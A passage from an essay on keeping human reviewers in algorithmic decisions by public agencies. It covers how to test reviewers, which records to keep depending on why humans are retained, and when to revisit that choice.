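If a reviewer's job is to catch mistakes, the agency could test her more fairly by slipping some files with known errors into her caseload, provided she could detect the errors from what she sees. Where the human role is meant to protect dignity, the agency could ask claimants whether anyone responded to what they said.

A mismatch between the reviewers' role and the agency's stated reason for keeping them may be an honest design mistake. The agency's response when someone points it out is often better evidence of its motives. An agency that wants local knowledge will arrange for reviewers to speak to claimants. One that stops mentioning local knowledge and starts defending the same reviewers as a matter of dignity probably has some other reason for keeping them.

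### What to record and when to revisit the choice

Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. The written justification could also state why the agency is keeping a human in the decision, because that reason determines which records the agency needs.

If the reason for keeping officials is that they may know things the system doesn't, they should record their own forecast before seeing the system's, then record their final decision and any facts they used that the system lacked. The agency can add the outcome later. If the reason is that people deserve a hearing, the agency should record who asked for one, how long they waited, how long the hearing lasted and what reasons they received. For a fixed procedure, the agency should record which version of the rules decided each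 claim, when it told people about changes, and whether identical test claims still get identical results.

An agency that relies on officials' knowledge should test that knowledge again whenever the form or the software changes, or when officials keep noting the same missing fact. An agency that holds hearings because claimants value them should reconsider them when the queue grows, the cost rises or claimants' wishes change. If claimants have a right to a hearing, such changes justify only looking for a better way to provide it.

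The agency should also set a fixed date to review the role, because the role can change without any formal decision. Assessors may replace home visits with telephone calls, and later only read the file, while the agency still promises on its website an assessor who knows the person.
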